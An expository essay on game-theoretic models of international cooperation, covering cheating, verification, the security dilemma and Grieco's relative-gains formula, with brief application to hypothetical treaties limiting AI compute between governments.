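# Fear of cheating and relative gains as separate obstacles to international agreements, including limits on AI

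## Two reasons a state may refuse an agreement that benefits it

In an international agreement, states promise to do something they would not do on their own, such as cut a tariff or stop building a certain missile. Governments sometimes refuse agreements that would leave every party better off. Scholars of international relations have offered two main explanations. A government may expect the other side to cheat, or it may expect the other side to comply fully but gain more, and worry about how a rival will use that advantage. In the 1980s and 1990s, two schools, the neoliberal institutionalists and the neorealists, debated how much each worry hinders cooperation. They argued about trade, money and arms, but the same question arises for agreements that would limit the development of artificial intelligence.

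### Anarchy and cooperation

Both schools start from anarchy. John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) uses the word to mean a system of independent states with no central authority above them, which can be peaceful or violent. A company whose supplier breaks a contract can go to court, and the court can seize the supplier's assets. A state whose partner breaks a treaty can complain, retaliate or look for allies, but it has no comparable court to turn to.

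Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) argues that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because they cannot give anyone else ultimate control over their conduct. The possibility of a broken promise can block a deal that would leave every state better off. Yet states do conclude arms control treaties and tariff truces, so anarchy makes cooperation difficult but not impossible. The puzzle is why cooperation succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

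Cooperation, too, has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Robert Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, distinguished it from harmony, in which the policies each government pursues for its own ends, without regard for the others, happen to help them, so no diplomacy is needed. Governments cooperate when their policies conflict, or might conflict, and they adjust them until each sees the other's policy as helping its own aims. If they make no attempt to adjust, the result is discord. Keohane's example was trade among friendly countries, which have to bargain even though consumers gain from cheap imports. Imports also hurt particular industries, and governments shield the ones with political influence, which harms producers abroad. Keohane took this idea of cooperation as mutual adjustment from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, and Helen Milner (1992), in *International Theories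 of Cooperation Among Nations*, found that scholars in the field had widely adopted it.

Some negotiations fail because no agreement would benefit both sides. Oye therefore advised anyone who observes a conflict to consider first whether the parties had any common interest. The United States and the Soviet Union would have none on arms control if both preferred an arms race, a situation that game theorists call Deadlock. Keohane warned against the opposite error, which is to infer from discord that interests must have clashed. Romeo and Juliet wanted the same thing, but a message went astray. The fear of cheating and the fear of unequal gains matter when some agreement would improve on the status quo for both sides and they still do not reach it.

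### Absolute and relative gains

A state can measure its gain from an agreement in two ways. Its absolute gain is what it gets compared with having no agreement. Its relative gain is what it gets minus what its partner gets. If a trade deal adds $2 billion a year to one country's income and $4 billion to the other's, the first country has an absolute gain of $2 billion and a relative gain of minus $2 billion. The first country is richer than before but has fallen further behind the second, or lost part of its lead.

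Mearsheimer compared the gains from cooperation to a pie. States that care only about absolute gains need to know that the pie is growing and that they will get some of the growth. States that also care about relative gains must agree on how to divide the pie, which makes any bargain harder. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the founding text of neorealism, had made the same point with a two-to-one split like the one above. Waltz wrote that states that feel insecure have to ask who will gain more, since the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other.

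A state can care about relative gains without being envious. Mearsheimer derived the concern from a few assumptions: no authority stands above states, each has some capacity to hurt the others, none can be certain of the others' present or future intentions, and all want to survive and think strategically about how to do so. Under those conditions, a government with no quarrel today still has a reason to watch its neighbour's growth, because it cannot know who will govern the neighbour in ten years.

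### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the fear of cheating is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. In Keohane's version, a district attorney questions two partners in crime separately. If both stay silent, each serves thirty days on a minor charge. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year when they could have served thirty days.

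Two states with an agreement can take the place of the prisoners. Each state can comply or cheat, so each has four possible payoffs. The usual letters are T (temptation), what a state gets by cheating while the other complies; R (reward), what each gets when both comply; P (punishment), what each gets when both cheat; and S (the "sucker's payoff"), what a state gets by complying while the other cheats. In this example, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The table gives state A's payoff first and state B's second.

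| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had complied.

Two motives drive this result. Greed is the step from 3 to 4, and self-protection is the step from 0 to 1. Self-protection can prevent cooperation even without greed, as a related game called Stag Hunt shows. A group of hunters has surrounded a stag, and if all of them hold their places, all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes, and that hunter eats lightly while the rest go hungry. No hunter wants to leave if the others will stay. But a rabbit is better than nothing, so, as Oye explained, the hunters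 can be sure of cooperating only if each believes that all the others will. The problem is worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player has good reason to doubt the other.

Even if the two states promise each other to comply, each still does better by cheating, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other complies and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. A penalty could change this. If some authority fined every cheater 2 points, cheating would yield 2 against a state that complies and −1 against one that cheats, so complying would be the better choice in both cases. Domestic courts do roughly this for contracts. Under anarchy, nobody collects the fine, so states have to find substitutes, such as the prospect of doing business again.

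If the parties play the game only once, only the order of the payoffs matters, so any numbers with T above R, R above P and P above S would give the same result. The standard definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S (here, 3 versus 2), so that two states do better by complying than by taking turns exploiting each other. The model assumes that a state cares only about its own payoff, so a payoff of 3 is worth the same to state A whether state B receives 3 or 30.

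### Two fears

A state may refuse an agreement that benefits it because it fears that the other side will cheat, or that the other side will comply and still gain more. The first fear concerns conduct after signing, while the second concerns the terms and would remain even if neither government could cheat.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are each building long-range missiles, and a proposed treaty would limit each to 50. In one version, the treaty saves each side $10 billion a year, and an equal limit suits both. But neither can see into the other's factories. If A stops at 50 and B secretly builds 200, A may discover this only when B begins to make demands. A's government therefore refuses to sign the treaty, even though it likes the terms.

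In another version, every missile is visible from space and inspectors live at every plant, so neither state can cheat. Because B's missiles cost far more to build than A's, the limit saves B $30 billion a year and A $10 billion. B can spend its savings on submarines, which the treaty does not cover. A gains $10 billion in absolute terms but loses $20 billion relative to B. If A's government thinks a war with B is possible, it may prefer to give up its own savings to deny B the larger sum.

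Either fear is enough to stop the deal, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Inspectors would rescue the treaty in the first version. In the second they are already there. A yearly payment of $10 billion from B to A would leave each side with $20 billion and remove the inequality in the second version, but it would not tell A anything about B's factories in the first. (Negotiators call such a transfer a side payment.)

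Both refusals can stem from a concern for relative position. Mearsheimer described the worry about cheating as a worry that the other side will break the agreement "and gain a relative advantage". The case of the secret missiles fits that description, because A fears the violation for the lead it would give B. The two fears differ in whether the rival gets ahead by breaking the agreement or by keeping it.

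### The exchange between neoliberals and neorealists

Neoliberal institutionalism took shape in the early 1980s, mainly in the work of four scholars. Arthur Stein published "Coordination and Collaboration" in 1982. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Keohane's book, and Charles Lipson's *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* followed in 1984. All four scholars relied heavily on the Prisoner's Dilemma and saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation between states with common interests. They argued that states have reason to keep their promises if they expect to deal with each other again and can find out who broke a promise.

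Realists had long held that anarchy leaves little room for lasting cooperation. Some earlier liberals had replied by doubting that states are self-interested, unified actors, as realists assume. Keohane accepted the realists' premises, including rational, self-interested states under anarchy, and set out to show that their pessimism does not follow, because institutions can make cooperation worthwhile for such states.

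Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the neoliberals had adopted only half of the realist premises. For realists, anarchy means that nobody enforces promises and that nobody protects a state from a stronger neighbour. States must therefore worry about both cheating and relative gains, but the neoliberals had built their theory around cheating alone. In Grieco's view, solving the problem of cheating would remove one obstacle to cooperation but leave a second. Robert Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's central claim that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes that its partners are gaining relatively more, even when it would itself receive "large absolute gains".

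On Grieco's reading of realism, some states may want to be first, but all states fear that others will advance at their expense. He called them "defensive positionalists" and proposed a formula in which a partner's larger payoff reduces the value of a state's own. Six years later, Mearsheimer took the harsher view that states try to maximise their power over others. Both versions predict that unequal gains will make agreement harder.

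The neoliberals had partly recognized the problem. Keohane had noted in 1984 that governments may resist a mutually beneficial deal "if it helps others more than themselves", though he connected this with goods such as status, which are worth having only if others have less. Lipson had expected states to be sensitive to relative gains in security matters. So the two sides disagreed about how widely the concern applies. Mearsheimer objected that it cannot be limited to military affairs, because armies depend on economies, and a gap in wealth can become a gap in arms.

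Lieshout argued that a state weighs an agreement against what will happen without one. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that profits more from the alliance than it does, so unequal gains are not always decisive, even for a state that minds them. In *Neorealism and Neoliberalism*, a 1993 volume of essays from the exchange, Keohane granted that he had made "a major mistake by underemphasizing distributive issues". In 1995, Keohane and Martin's *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* denied that their school was concerned only with cheating. They argued that whether relative gains matter was by then the wrong question, because how much they matter depends on such things as the number of major states and whether military technology favours attack or defence.

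Mearsheimer rejected the argument that states need not worry about relative gains if they cannot cheat one another. He argued that a state that gains more, even fairly, can still use the gain to fund coercion or an attack. Suppose two rival governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train an AI model, and each could check whether the other was complying. By Mearsheimer's reasoning, each might still fear that the other would gain more from the agreement. Keohane and Martin would first ask under what conditions that fear matters.

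## Fear of cheating, and why it weighs more in security than in trade

Two states that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once will both cheat, although each would do better if both complied. But governments usually deal with each other repeatedly. If Canada or the United States breaks a tariff agreement, it will still have to trade with the other afterward. Neoliberals argued that this gives even a selfish government a reason to keep its promises. That reason is stronger in trade than in arms control, where one violation can do far more harm and is often easier to hide.

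### Repeated play

Suppose states A and B play the game every year with the same payoffs as before (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). B complies as long as A does, but if A ever cheats, B will cheat in every later year. A gets 3 a year if it keeps complying. If it cheats, it gets 4 this year but only 1 in each later year, because its best reply to B's cheating is to cheat too. A therefore gains one point this year by cheating and loses two points in every later year.

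Whether that is a good bargain depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a state values the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 points today, and a point the year after is worth 0.81. An impatient government has a low δ, and so does one that doubts the relationship will last. A payoff of x in every period is worth x + δx + δ²x and so on, which adds up to x/(1−δ). A will comply if

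R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

The left side is the value of complying for good, and the right side is the value of cheating now and living with the consequences. Multiplying by (1−δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With these payoffs the threshold is (4−3)/(4−1), or 1/3. A state that values next year at least a third as much as this year has no reason to cheat on a partner that would retaliate in this way. Scholars call the influence of later rounds on today's choice the "shadow of the future". If the game is played only once, δ is zero and cheating is again the best choice.

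The argument also works only if the players do not know which round will be the last. If a treaty will certainly end after ten years, nobody can punish cheating in the tenth, so both sides will cheat then. Compliance in the ninth year therefore earns no reward in the tenth, so both sides will cheat in the ninth year too, and so on back to the first.

Permanent retaliation is harsh, because one misread satellite photograph would end a treaty for good. Tit-for-tat is milder. A player complies in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to enter computer programs in a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won, and it won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. With the payoffs used here, it deters cheating at the same threshold as permanent retaliation. A state that cheats once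 and then returns to compliance gets 4 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. It gains one point now and loses three next year, so it is no better off if δ is at least 1/3.

Lipson stressed that tit-for-tat is stable only if retaliation is prompt. With these payoffs, if B needed three years to respond, A would collect 4 points in each of those years, and the discount factor needed to deter A under permanent retaliation would rise from 1/3 to about 0.69.

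Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A state that expects its partner to cheat every year still does best by cheating every year itself. Two governments could expect to deal with each other for a long time, understand this, and still both keep cheating.

### Detection

So far B has always known when A cheated. Suppose instead that B discovers cheating in one period before the next with probability q, the detection probability. A still gains T−R by cheating once. If B finds out, A loses R−P in every later period, a loss worth δ(R−P)/(1−δ) today. If B does not find out, A loses nothing. A will comply if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

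T−R ≤ qδ(R−P)/(1−δ).

Solving for q gives the least detection that will keep A honest:

q ≥ (T−R)(1−δ)/(δ(R−P)).

The table shows this for three values of T, keeping δ at 0.9, R at 3 and P at 1. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured T for a real treaty.

| Payoff for cheating alone (T) | Gain over complying (T−R) | Detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 13 | 10 | 0.56 |
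| 22 | 19 | more than 1 |

When the temptation is small, a 6 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the cheater would be risking a long and profitable relationship for one point. At T = 13, the inspectors must catch more than half of all violations. At T = 22, no amount of monitoring is enough, because even a state certain that its partner would discover the violation by next year would take the 22 points and accept the punishment.

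(If S stayed at 0, the larger values of T would break the rule that R must exceed the average of T and S. It has to fall below −7 when T is 13 and below −16 when T is 22. That suits the case of arms, where the cheater's advantage is usually the victim's loss.)

The formula optimistically assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state and that the victim will carry out its threat for ever. If the victim would stop sooner, detection would have to be better. The formula also assumes, pessimistically, that a violation missed in its first year stays hidden, whereas a secret factory may be discovered later.

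### The cost of being cheated

Neither threshold includes S, the payoff for complying while the other side cheats, because both concern a state's temptation to cheat on a partner it expects to comply. But a government must also decide whether to risk complying when it is unsure about its partner, and that decision depends heavily on S.

The political scientist Robert Jervis used the four payoffs in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to examine when states are likely to cooperate. Cooperation becomes more likely as R and S rise, as T and P fall, and as each side grows more confident that the other will comply. In Jervis's view, the fear of being exploited has the strongest influence on whether states cooperate.

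A small calculation shows the effect of S. Suppose each state either complies until the other cheats or cheats from the start, detection is perfect and δ is 0.9. Over the whole relationship, two compliers get 30 points each and two cheaters get 10 each. If one cheats and the other complies at first, the cheater gets 13 and the victim 9. These totals rank in the same order as the payoffs in the Stag Hunt. Each side does best when both cooperate and worst when it cooperates alone. Jervis had noted this likeness between the Stag Hunt and an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

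With those totals, complying is the better bet for A if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 18 chance that B will comply too. If S falls from 0 to −50, making the first betrayal a disaster, the victim's total drops from 9 to −41, and A needs to be 75 per cent confident that B will comply. Neither state has become greedier, and the reward for cooperation is the same, but a government with ordinary doubts about its rival will now refuse.

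States differ in how much betrayal they can survive. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent with some calm, because it was an island and could stop an aggressor once the aggressor's aims were clear. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and might be in grave danger by then. Jervis used this difference to explain why Austria claimed a right to intervene in other states' affairs and Britain rejected it. A state that can survive a first attack can wait to see what its rival does and then respond.

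Americans had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union moved ahead for a time. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. The two camps disagreed about S, which is how bad it would be to hold back while the other side did not.

A state can therefore encourage cooperation by making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American defence analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be better off if the Soviets protected their missiles against attack. The United States would lose some ability to threaten the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders would have less reason to act on a false alarm. States can also break a large exchange into small steps, so that each can see whether the other has kept its word before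 risking much more.

For Jervis, the best situation is one in which a state loses little if its partner cheats but loses a lot over time if cooperation collapses. The state can then risk trusting its partner, and it has good reason not to cheat.

### The security dilemma

Even two governments that want only to keep what they have may end up arming against each other. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem Jervis called the security dilemma. A householder, by contrast, can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but any navy that could do so could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, British leaders believed it was meant for use against them. Jervis thought they were right about the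 German fleet but often overlooked how threatening their own was.

The dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. A government that knows its own weapons are for defence may assume that its rivals know this too. If a rival objects or arms in response, the government concludes that the rival must be planning an attack. The rival may reason the same way.

The right policy towards a state depends on its motives. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) distinguishes greedy states, which the standard advice is to deter, from insecure states, for which the choice is harder because of the security dilemma. A military build-up may restrain a greedy state but frighten an insecure one into building up its own forces. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the count alone why a government wants them.

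Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends largely on two features of military technology. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. A simple test is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If this is well under a dollar, both can be safe at similar levels of spending, and an arms race will tend to die down. Another test is whether states do better to strike first with their existing forces or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis can push two frightened governments into a war that neither wanted.

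The other feature is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state can buy defensive weapons without alarming its neighbours, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals something about its plans. The two features combine to give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell the weapons apart** | The most dangerous case: states that want only safety arm and act like aggressors | Arms still cause some alarm, but states can be safe at the same time |
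| **States can tell the weapons apart** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may still pay | The safest case: protection threatens nobody, and attack is costly |

Beliefs about technology can matter as much as the technology itself. Before 1914, most European leaders expected the next war to be short and thought that whoever moved first would gain a decisive lead. So they signed up allies in advance, reacted sharply to one another's arms spending and, when war seemed likely, felt strong pressure to strike first. They were wrong, because machine guns and trenches gave the defence the advantage. Jervis wrote that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody.

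In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an advantage for attack raises T, the payoff for cheating while the other side complies, and lowers S, the payoff for complying while the other side cheats. This is because a state that gets ahead can use its lead, and a state that falls behind may not survive. Cheating is also harder to detect when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Inspectors may find a new missile and still be unable to tell whether it breaks a treaty that allows defensive ones.

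Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of international cooperation, and that a security dilemma need not have the effects that others ascribe to it. According to Lipson, Wagner showed that states can cooperate even in a single game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma if they make an indefinite series of moves within it. This is a fair objection to treating every violation as one sudden act, since building an illegal missile force takes years, and a rival that notices the first silo can respond before the last is built. The objection is weaker when a violation is quick or nobody sees the early moves.

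### Why trade is different

States face the same anarchy in trade as in military affairs, yet by the 1980s the rich market economies had elaborate rules for trade and money, while cooperation between military rivals was rarer and more fragile. Lipson concluded that anarchy is necessary for the security dilemma but cannot fully explain it, since anarchy also exists alongside extensive economic cooperation.

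Lipson pointed to two differences between security and trade. A state that cooperates on security while its partner does not may suffer an immediate and possibly grave loss. It also runs a greater risk of failing to monitor what its partner decides and does. These dangers make each other worse, because a government can tolerate poor monitoring if an undetected violation would do little harm, or a serious threat if it is sure to see the threat coming.

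The grave loss corresponds to a low S, and inadequate monitoring to a low q. T is often high as well, because a state that disarms its rival by deceit gains what the rival loses. Trade resembles the top row of the table above, where T is 4 and a small chance of detection is enough for an agreement to hold. Some military agreements are more like those in the lower rows, which need good monitoring or would fail even with perfect monitoring.

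Suppose a government secretly subsidises its steel mills in breach of a trade agreement. Foreign mills lose orders and complain to their governments, which may take a year or two to prove the case. Some workers will lose their jobs in the meantime, but the injured country will still be about as able to put a duty on the steel as it was before the violation. If the same government secretly builds missiles, no foreign company loses sales or complains. The victim must look for the violation itself, and by the time it finds the missiles it may be in a much weaker position to object.

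Monitoring is not always easy in trade. Tariffs are public, but governments can also block imports through product standards and purchasing rules that foreigners may not notice. Lipson counted making such barriers more visible to foreign producers as a major achievement of the Tokyo Round, the trade negotiations of 1973 to 1979. Economic moves are not always gradual either. The sudden ones came mainly in monetary affairs, most notably the American decision of 15 August 1971 to stop converting dollars into gold.

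Doubts about monitoring recurred in arms control. Opponents of SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear forces, emphasised how hard it would be to check compliance. Lipson attributed this difficulty to the particular weapons, the terms of the treaty and the limits of surveillance without inspectors on the ground, so a different weapon or a better-drafted limit could have been easier to monitor.

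Lipson attributed only part of the contrast to cheating. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* notes that Lipson also expected states to be sensitive to relative gains, but only in security relationships. The scarcity of arms agreements is therefore not enough to show that fear of cheating is the cause, because a theory based on relative gains would also predict it.

### What institutions can do

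States that fear cheating can try to change the conditions under which they deal with each other, and Keohane argued that international regimes help them do so. A regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures that governments accept in some area, such as trade or exchange rates. It may or may not have its own organisation. Regimes make it easier for states to punish and reward each other, but they do not act as a world government and usually have little power to punish anyone themselves.

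One way is to supply information. If members must publish their tariffs, report their stockpiles or admit inspectors, each can see more of what the others are doing, and q rises. Agreed rules also clarify what counts as cheating. Without them, two governments may each believe it is retaliating against the other's violation.

Regimes can also strengthen the "shadow of the future", the influence of expected future dealings on how states act now. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) lists four things that make it effective: long time horizons, stakes that stay fairly regular, reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when they change course. Regular meetings and standing rules help with several of these. A finance minister who will negotiate with the same colleagues every spring has a reason not to deceive them this spring, and a reputation for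 breaking one agreement can make the next one harder to reach.

Finally, regimes link issues. If cheating on steel also endangers an agreement on farm goods, the cheater has more to lose. This raises R−P in the detection formula. With T = 13, a second agreement worth another 2 points a year would double R−P from 2 to 4 and cut the detection needed from 0.56 to 0.28, provided that cheating on the first agreement would end both.

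That proviso is hard to meet. Lipson observed that separate regimes are usually managed by separate ministries with their own interests. If a partner offends the defence ministry, the trade ministry may not want to sacrifice its own agreements in response. So governments find it easier to link this year's trade policy to next year's than to link trade to arms. Linkage also gives the less dependent partner leverage. Jervis cited Charles de Gaulle, the French president, whose threats to break up the European Common Market won concessions because the other members valued it so much.

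Keohane also argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Once governments have agreed on rules and learned to work with them, starting again would be hard, so a regime can survive conditions in which nobody could have built it. This is little help to two military rivals with no such history, because they have to begin cooperating before they have the institution that would make cooperation safer.

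### When the victim can no longer retaliate

All these remedies assume that the victim can punish the cheater after discovering the violation. This is nearly always true in trade. Axelrod and Keohane accepted that security can be different, because a state may be able to limit or destroy its opponent's capacity to retaliate. They cited German leaders in 1914 who thought that a quick victory would solve their country's security problems for good. A state that expects its victim to be unable to retaliate has little reason to fear punishment for cheating.

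The earlier calculation changes if cheating can bring a permanent advantage. Suppose that A cheats, B fails to discover it within a year, and A's lead is by then so large that B can never respond effectively. A collects T in every later year instead of falling back to P. If B does discover the violation in time, A gets T once and P afterwards, as before. A will now comply only if

q ≥ (T−R)/(δ(T−P)).

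When one successful violation settles the matter, the detection needed at δ = 0.9 rises from 0.06 to 0.37 with T = 4, and from 0.56 to 0.93 with T = 13. These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that patience generally reduces the need for detection less in this case than in the ordinary repeated game. With T = 4, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the required q from 0.06 to about 0.005 in the ordinary game, but only from 0.37 to 0.34 when one successful violation is decisive. This is because a more patient state cares more about the future rewards of winning as well as those of cooperation.

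An institution that gives states more reason to value future cooperation will therefore do little good here. The victim needs enough warning to act before the violator's advantage becomes decisive, and the time it has to act is the response window. If a secret programme takes five years to produce a decisive lead and inspectors are likely to find it within one, the victim has time to restart its own programme or gather allies. If the programme takes six months, the same inspectors may find it too late. Comparing the time to detection with the time to a decisive lead would matter just as much for a limit on AI.

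Governments can widen the window by finding violations sooner or by making themselves harder to defeat. The second approach brings back the security dilemma. A state may keep spare factories or a reserve of weapons so that it can respond if its partner cheats, but the partner may see them as a means to break the treaty first.

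## Relative gains: refusing an agreement that everyone would keep

Inspectors can make a treaty harder to break, but they cannot change what each side gains if both keep it. States would still face Waltz's question, "Who will gain more?" In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco turned that question into an account of what states want, with a formula for how much a state minds its partner gaining more.

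### Fear of falling behind

The problem can arise even when neither government is hostile, since today's partner may be an enemy later. The French theorist Raymond Aron wrote that international relations "take place within the shadow of war", a less hopeful image than the neoliberals' "shadow of the future".

Grieco's "defensive positionalist" is positional because it judges how well it is doing by comparing itself with others. It is defensive because its basic aim, in a passage Lieshout quotes, is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities".

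The political scientist Joanne Gowa had read Waltz differently, suggesting in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book that a state may try to increase both its own payoff and its lead over another state. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* accepts that some states do this but denies that realism requires it. Waltz, too, had denied that every state tries to maximise its power.

Suppose one deal gives A and B 4 points each, and another gives A 4 and B only 2. If A is strictly defensive, it has no reason to prefer the second deal, because under both deals it gets 4 points and is not behind. If A is the kind of state Gowa described, it prefers the second deal because it comes out ahead. Two defensive states can both be content with equal gains, but if each state wants to be ahead, at least one will be disappointed.

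### The formula

Grieco wrote the value of an agreement to a state as

U = V − k(W − V).

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k, the sensitivity coefficient, measures how much the state minds a gap between them. If k is zero, U equals V and the state cares only about its own payoff, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If k is 1, U is one point lower than V for each point by which the partner is ahead.

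The formula can also be written as U = (1+k)V − kW. This form shows how much of its own gain a state would give up to reduce its partner's. At k = 1, A would give up one point of its own to take two points from B. As k rises, the amount A would give up approaches one point for each point B loses.

Grieco expected k to vary with the relationship and with the kind of gain. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, study notes on Grieco's later book, lists the main influences. k is lower between long-standing allies with a common enemy, and higher when a state is in relative decline or when its partner could easily turn gains into military strength. A country might therefore ignore a neighbour's larger profits from selling cheese but object to similar profits from building rockets. Grieco's second 1988 article, *Realist Theory and the Problem of International Cooperation*, explored such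 influences with an amended Prisoner's Dilemma.

Grieco compared k to the "defence coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races. Richardson's coefficient measures how strongly a state believes it must match increases in a rival's weapons, and both coefficients represent fear of another state. Nobody can observe k directly, so an analyst who sees a state refuse a deal can always say afterwards that its k must have been high. The formula is useful for working out what follows from a given level of concern, but it cannot show that a particular government had that concern.

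In 1988 Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies. Lieshout noted that Grieco's book, published two years later, allowed an exception for allies who face a clear and immediate threat.

### An unequal deal with perfect verification

Suppose A and B can each see everything the other does, so neither can cheat. With no deal, each gets 1 point. With the deal, A gets 3 and B gets 5.

Without a deal there is no gap, so A values the outcome at 1 whatever its k. With the deal, B is 2 points ahead, so A values the outcome at 3 − 2k. That is 3 at k = 0 and 2 at k = 0.5, so A signs in both cases. At k = 1 the deal is worth 1 to A, the same as no deal. At any higher k A refuses, even though the deal would triple its own payoff and it has no doubt that B would comply.

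The Knowt notes call this result "Amended Deadlock". Both states would gain points from the agreement, but A prefers having no agreement, so by A's ranking the two no longer have a common interest in making one.

The deal's yearly value to A, 3 − 2k, does not depend on the detection probability q or the discount factor δ. Better monitoring would only make it more certain that B receives its 5 points. If k is 1.5, the deal is worth 0 a year to A, against 1 a year without it, so A loses a point every year. The total loss over an indefinite relationship grows with A's patience, from 10 points at δ = 0.9 to 100 points at δ = 0.99. A long future encourages states to honour an agreement whose terms they like, but it also increases the total loss to a state that objects to the gap in gains.

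A side payment solves the problem. If B gives A one of its points, each gets 4, and because there is no gap, A values the deal at 4 whatever its k. B therefore never has to give more than one point, and it still gains 3 points compared with no deal. A smaller payment will often be enough, since each point transferred narrows the gap by two. At k = 2, A would accept as little as 0.4 of a point. A would then have 3.4 and B 4.6, which A values at 1, the same as no deal. Any larger payment would make A prefer the deal.

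Shrinking the whole agreement does not help in the same way. Halving it would give A 2 and B 3, and A would still refuse at any k above 1, because its gain and the gap would both halve. A more limited agreement helps only if negotiators cut the parts from which B gains most.

### How the concern makes cheating worse

Relative gains matter even when the terms are equal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), both states get the same payoff if both comply or both cheat, so R and P stay the same at any k. A state that cheats alone gets 4 while its partner gets 0, so the formula raises T to 4 + 4k and lowers S to −4k.

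Putting these values into the condition for repeated play gives the discount factor that keeps a state honest under permanent retaliation:

δ ≥ (1+4k)/(3+4k).

The table also gives the detection needed when δ is 0.9, from the earlier formula for q.

| k | Cheating alone (T) | Complying alone (S) | Discount factor needed (δ) | Detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
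| 1 | 8 | −4 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 12 | −8 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

A state with k = 2 must give much more weight to the future than a state with k = 0, and its partner must be about nine times as likely to catch it cheating. Above k = 4.25, even certain detection by the next year would not deter it from cheating at this discount factor. At k = 2, A must also see at least an even chance that B will comply before it risks complying itself, up from 1 in 18 at k = 0.

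This result depends on the formula rewarding a state for being ahead, which fits badly with Grieco's description of states as defensive positionalists that fear falling behind. Grieco intended the reward, writing that gaps in a state's favour "add to its utility", although gaps in its partner's favour mattered more. Wanting to be ahead is close to the motive Gowa had described.

A strictly defensive version would count the gap only when the partner is ahead. T would then stay at 4, so deterring cheating would require the same discount factor and detection as at k = 0. S would still fall to −4k, so A would lose more if B cheated. At k = 2, A would want to be about 35 per cent confident that B would comply, up from about 6 per cent. So if states are as defensive as Grieco claimed, a concern for relative gains makes them harder to reassure but no more tempted to cheat.

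### Closing the gap

Remedies for unequal gains change the terms of an agreement. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* gives several examples from Europe. Special subsidies helped bring Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, the exchange-rate arrangement of 1979. After Americans complained about carrying too much of the burden of Europe's defence, West Germany ran "offset" programmes to reduce the foreign currency the United States spent on its commitment.

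Norway opposed Nordic trade cooperation for most of the 1950s and 1960s because it doubted that it would get a satisfactory share of the gains from trade with Sweden. It became more willing at the end of the 1960s, when it worried less about its share. Sweden also offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank, and much of that money would support Norwegian industry. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues had used Norway and Sweden as an example of a "security community", a group of states with real assurance that they will not fight each other. If Norway still worried about Sweden's gains, that supports Grieco's claim that k is above zero even among friends.

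But Norway may have wanted a larger share simply because a larger share is worth more. A subsidy raises the recipient's own payoff as well as narrowing the gap, so even a government that doesn't care about the gap (a k of zero) would hold out for one if it thought the other side would pay. The same explanation fits Italy and Ireland. These cases show that governments bargain over the division of gains and that transfers can bring in reluctant partners, but not that fear of a stronger partner caused the reluctance.

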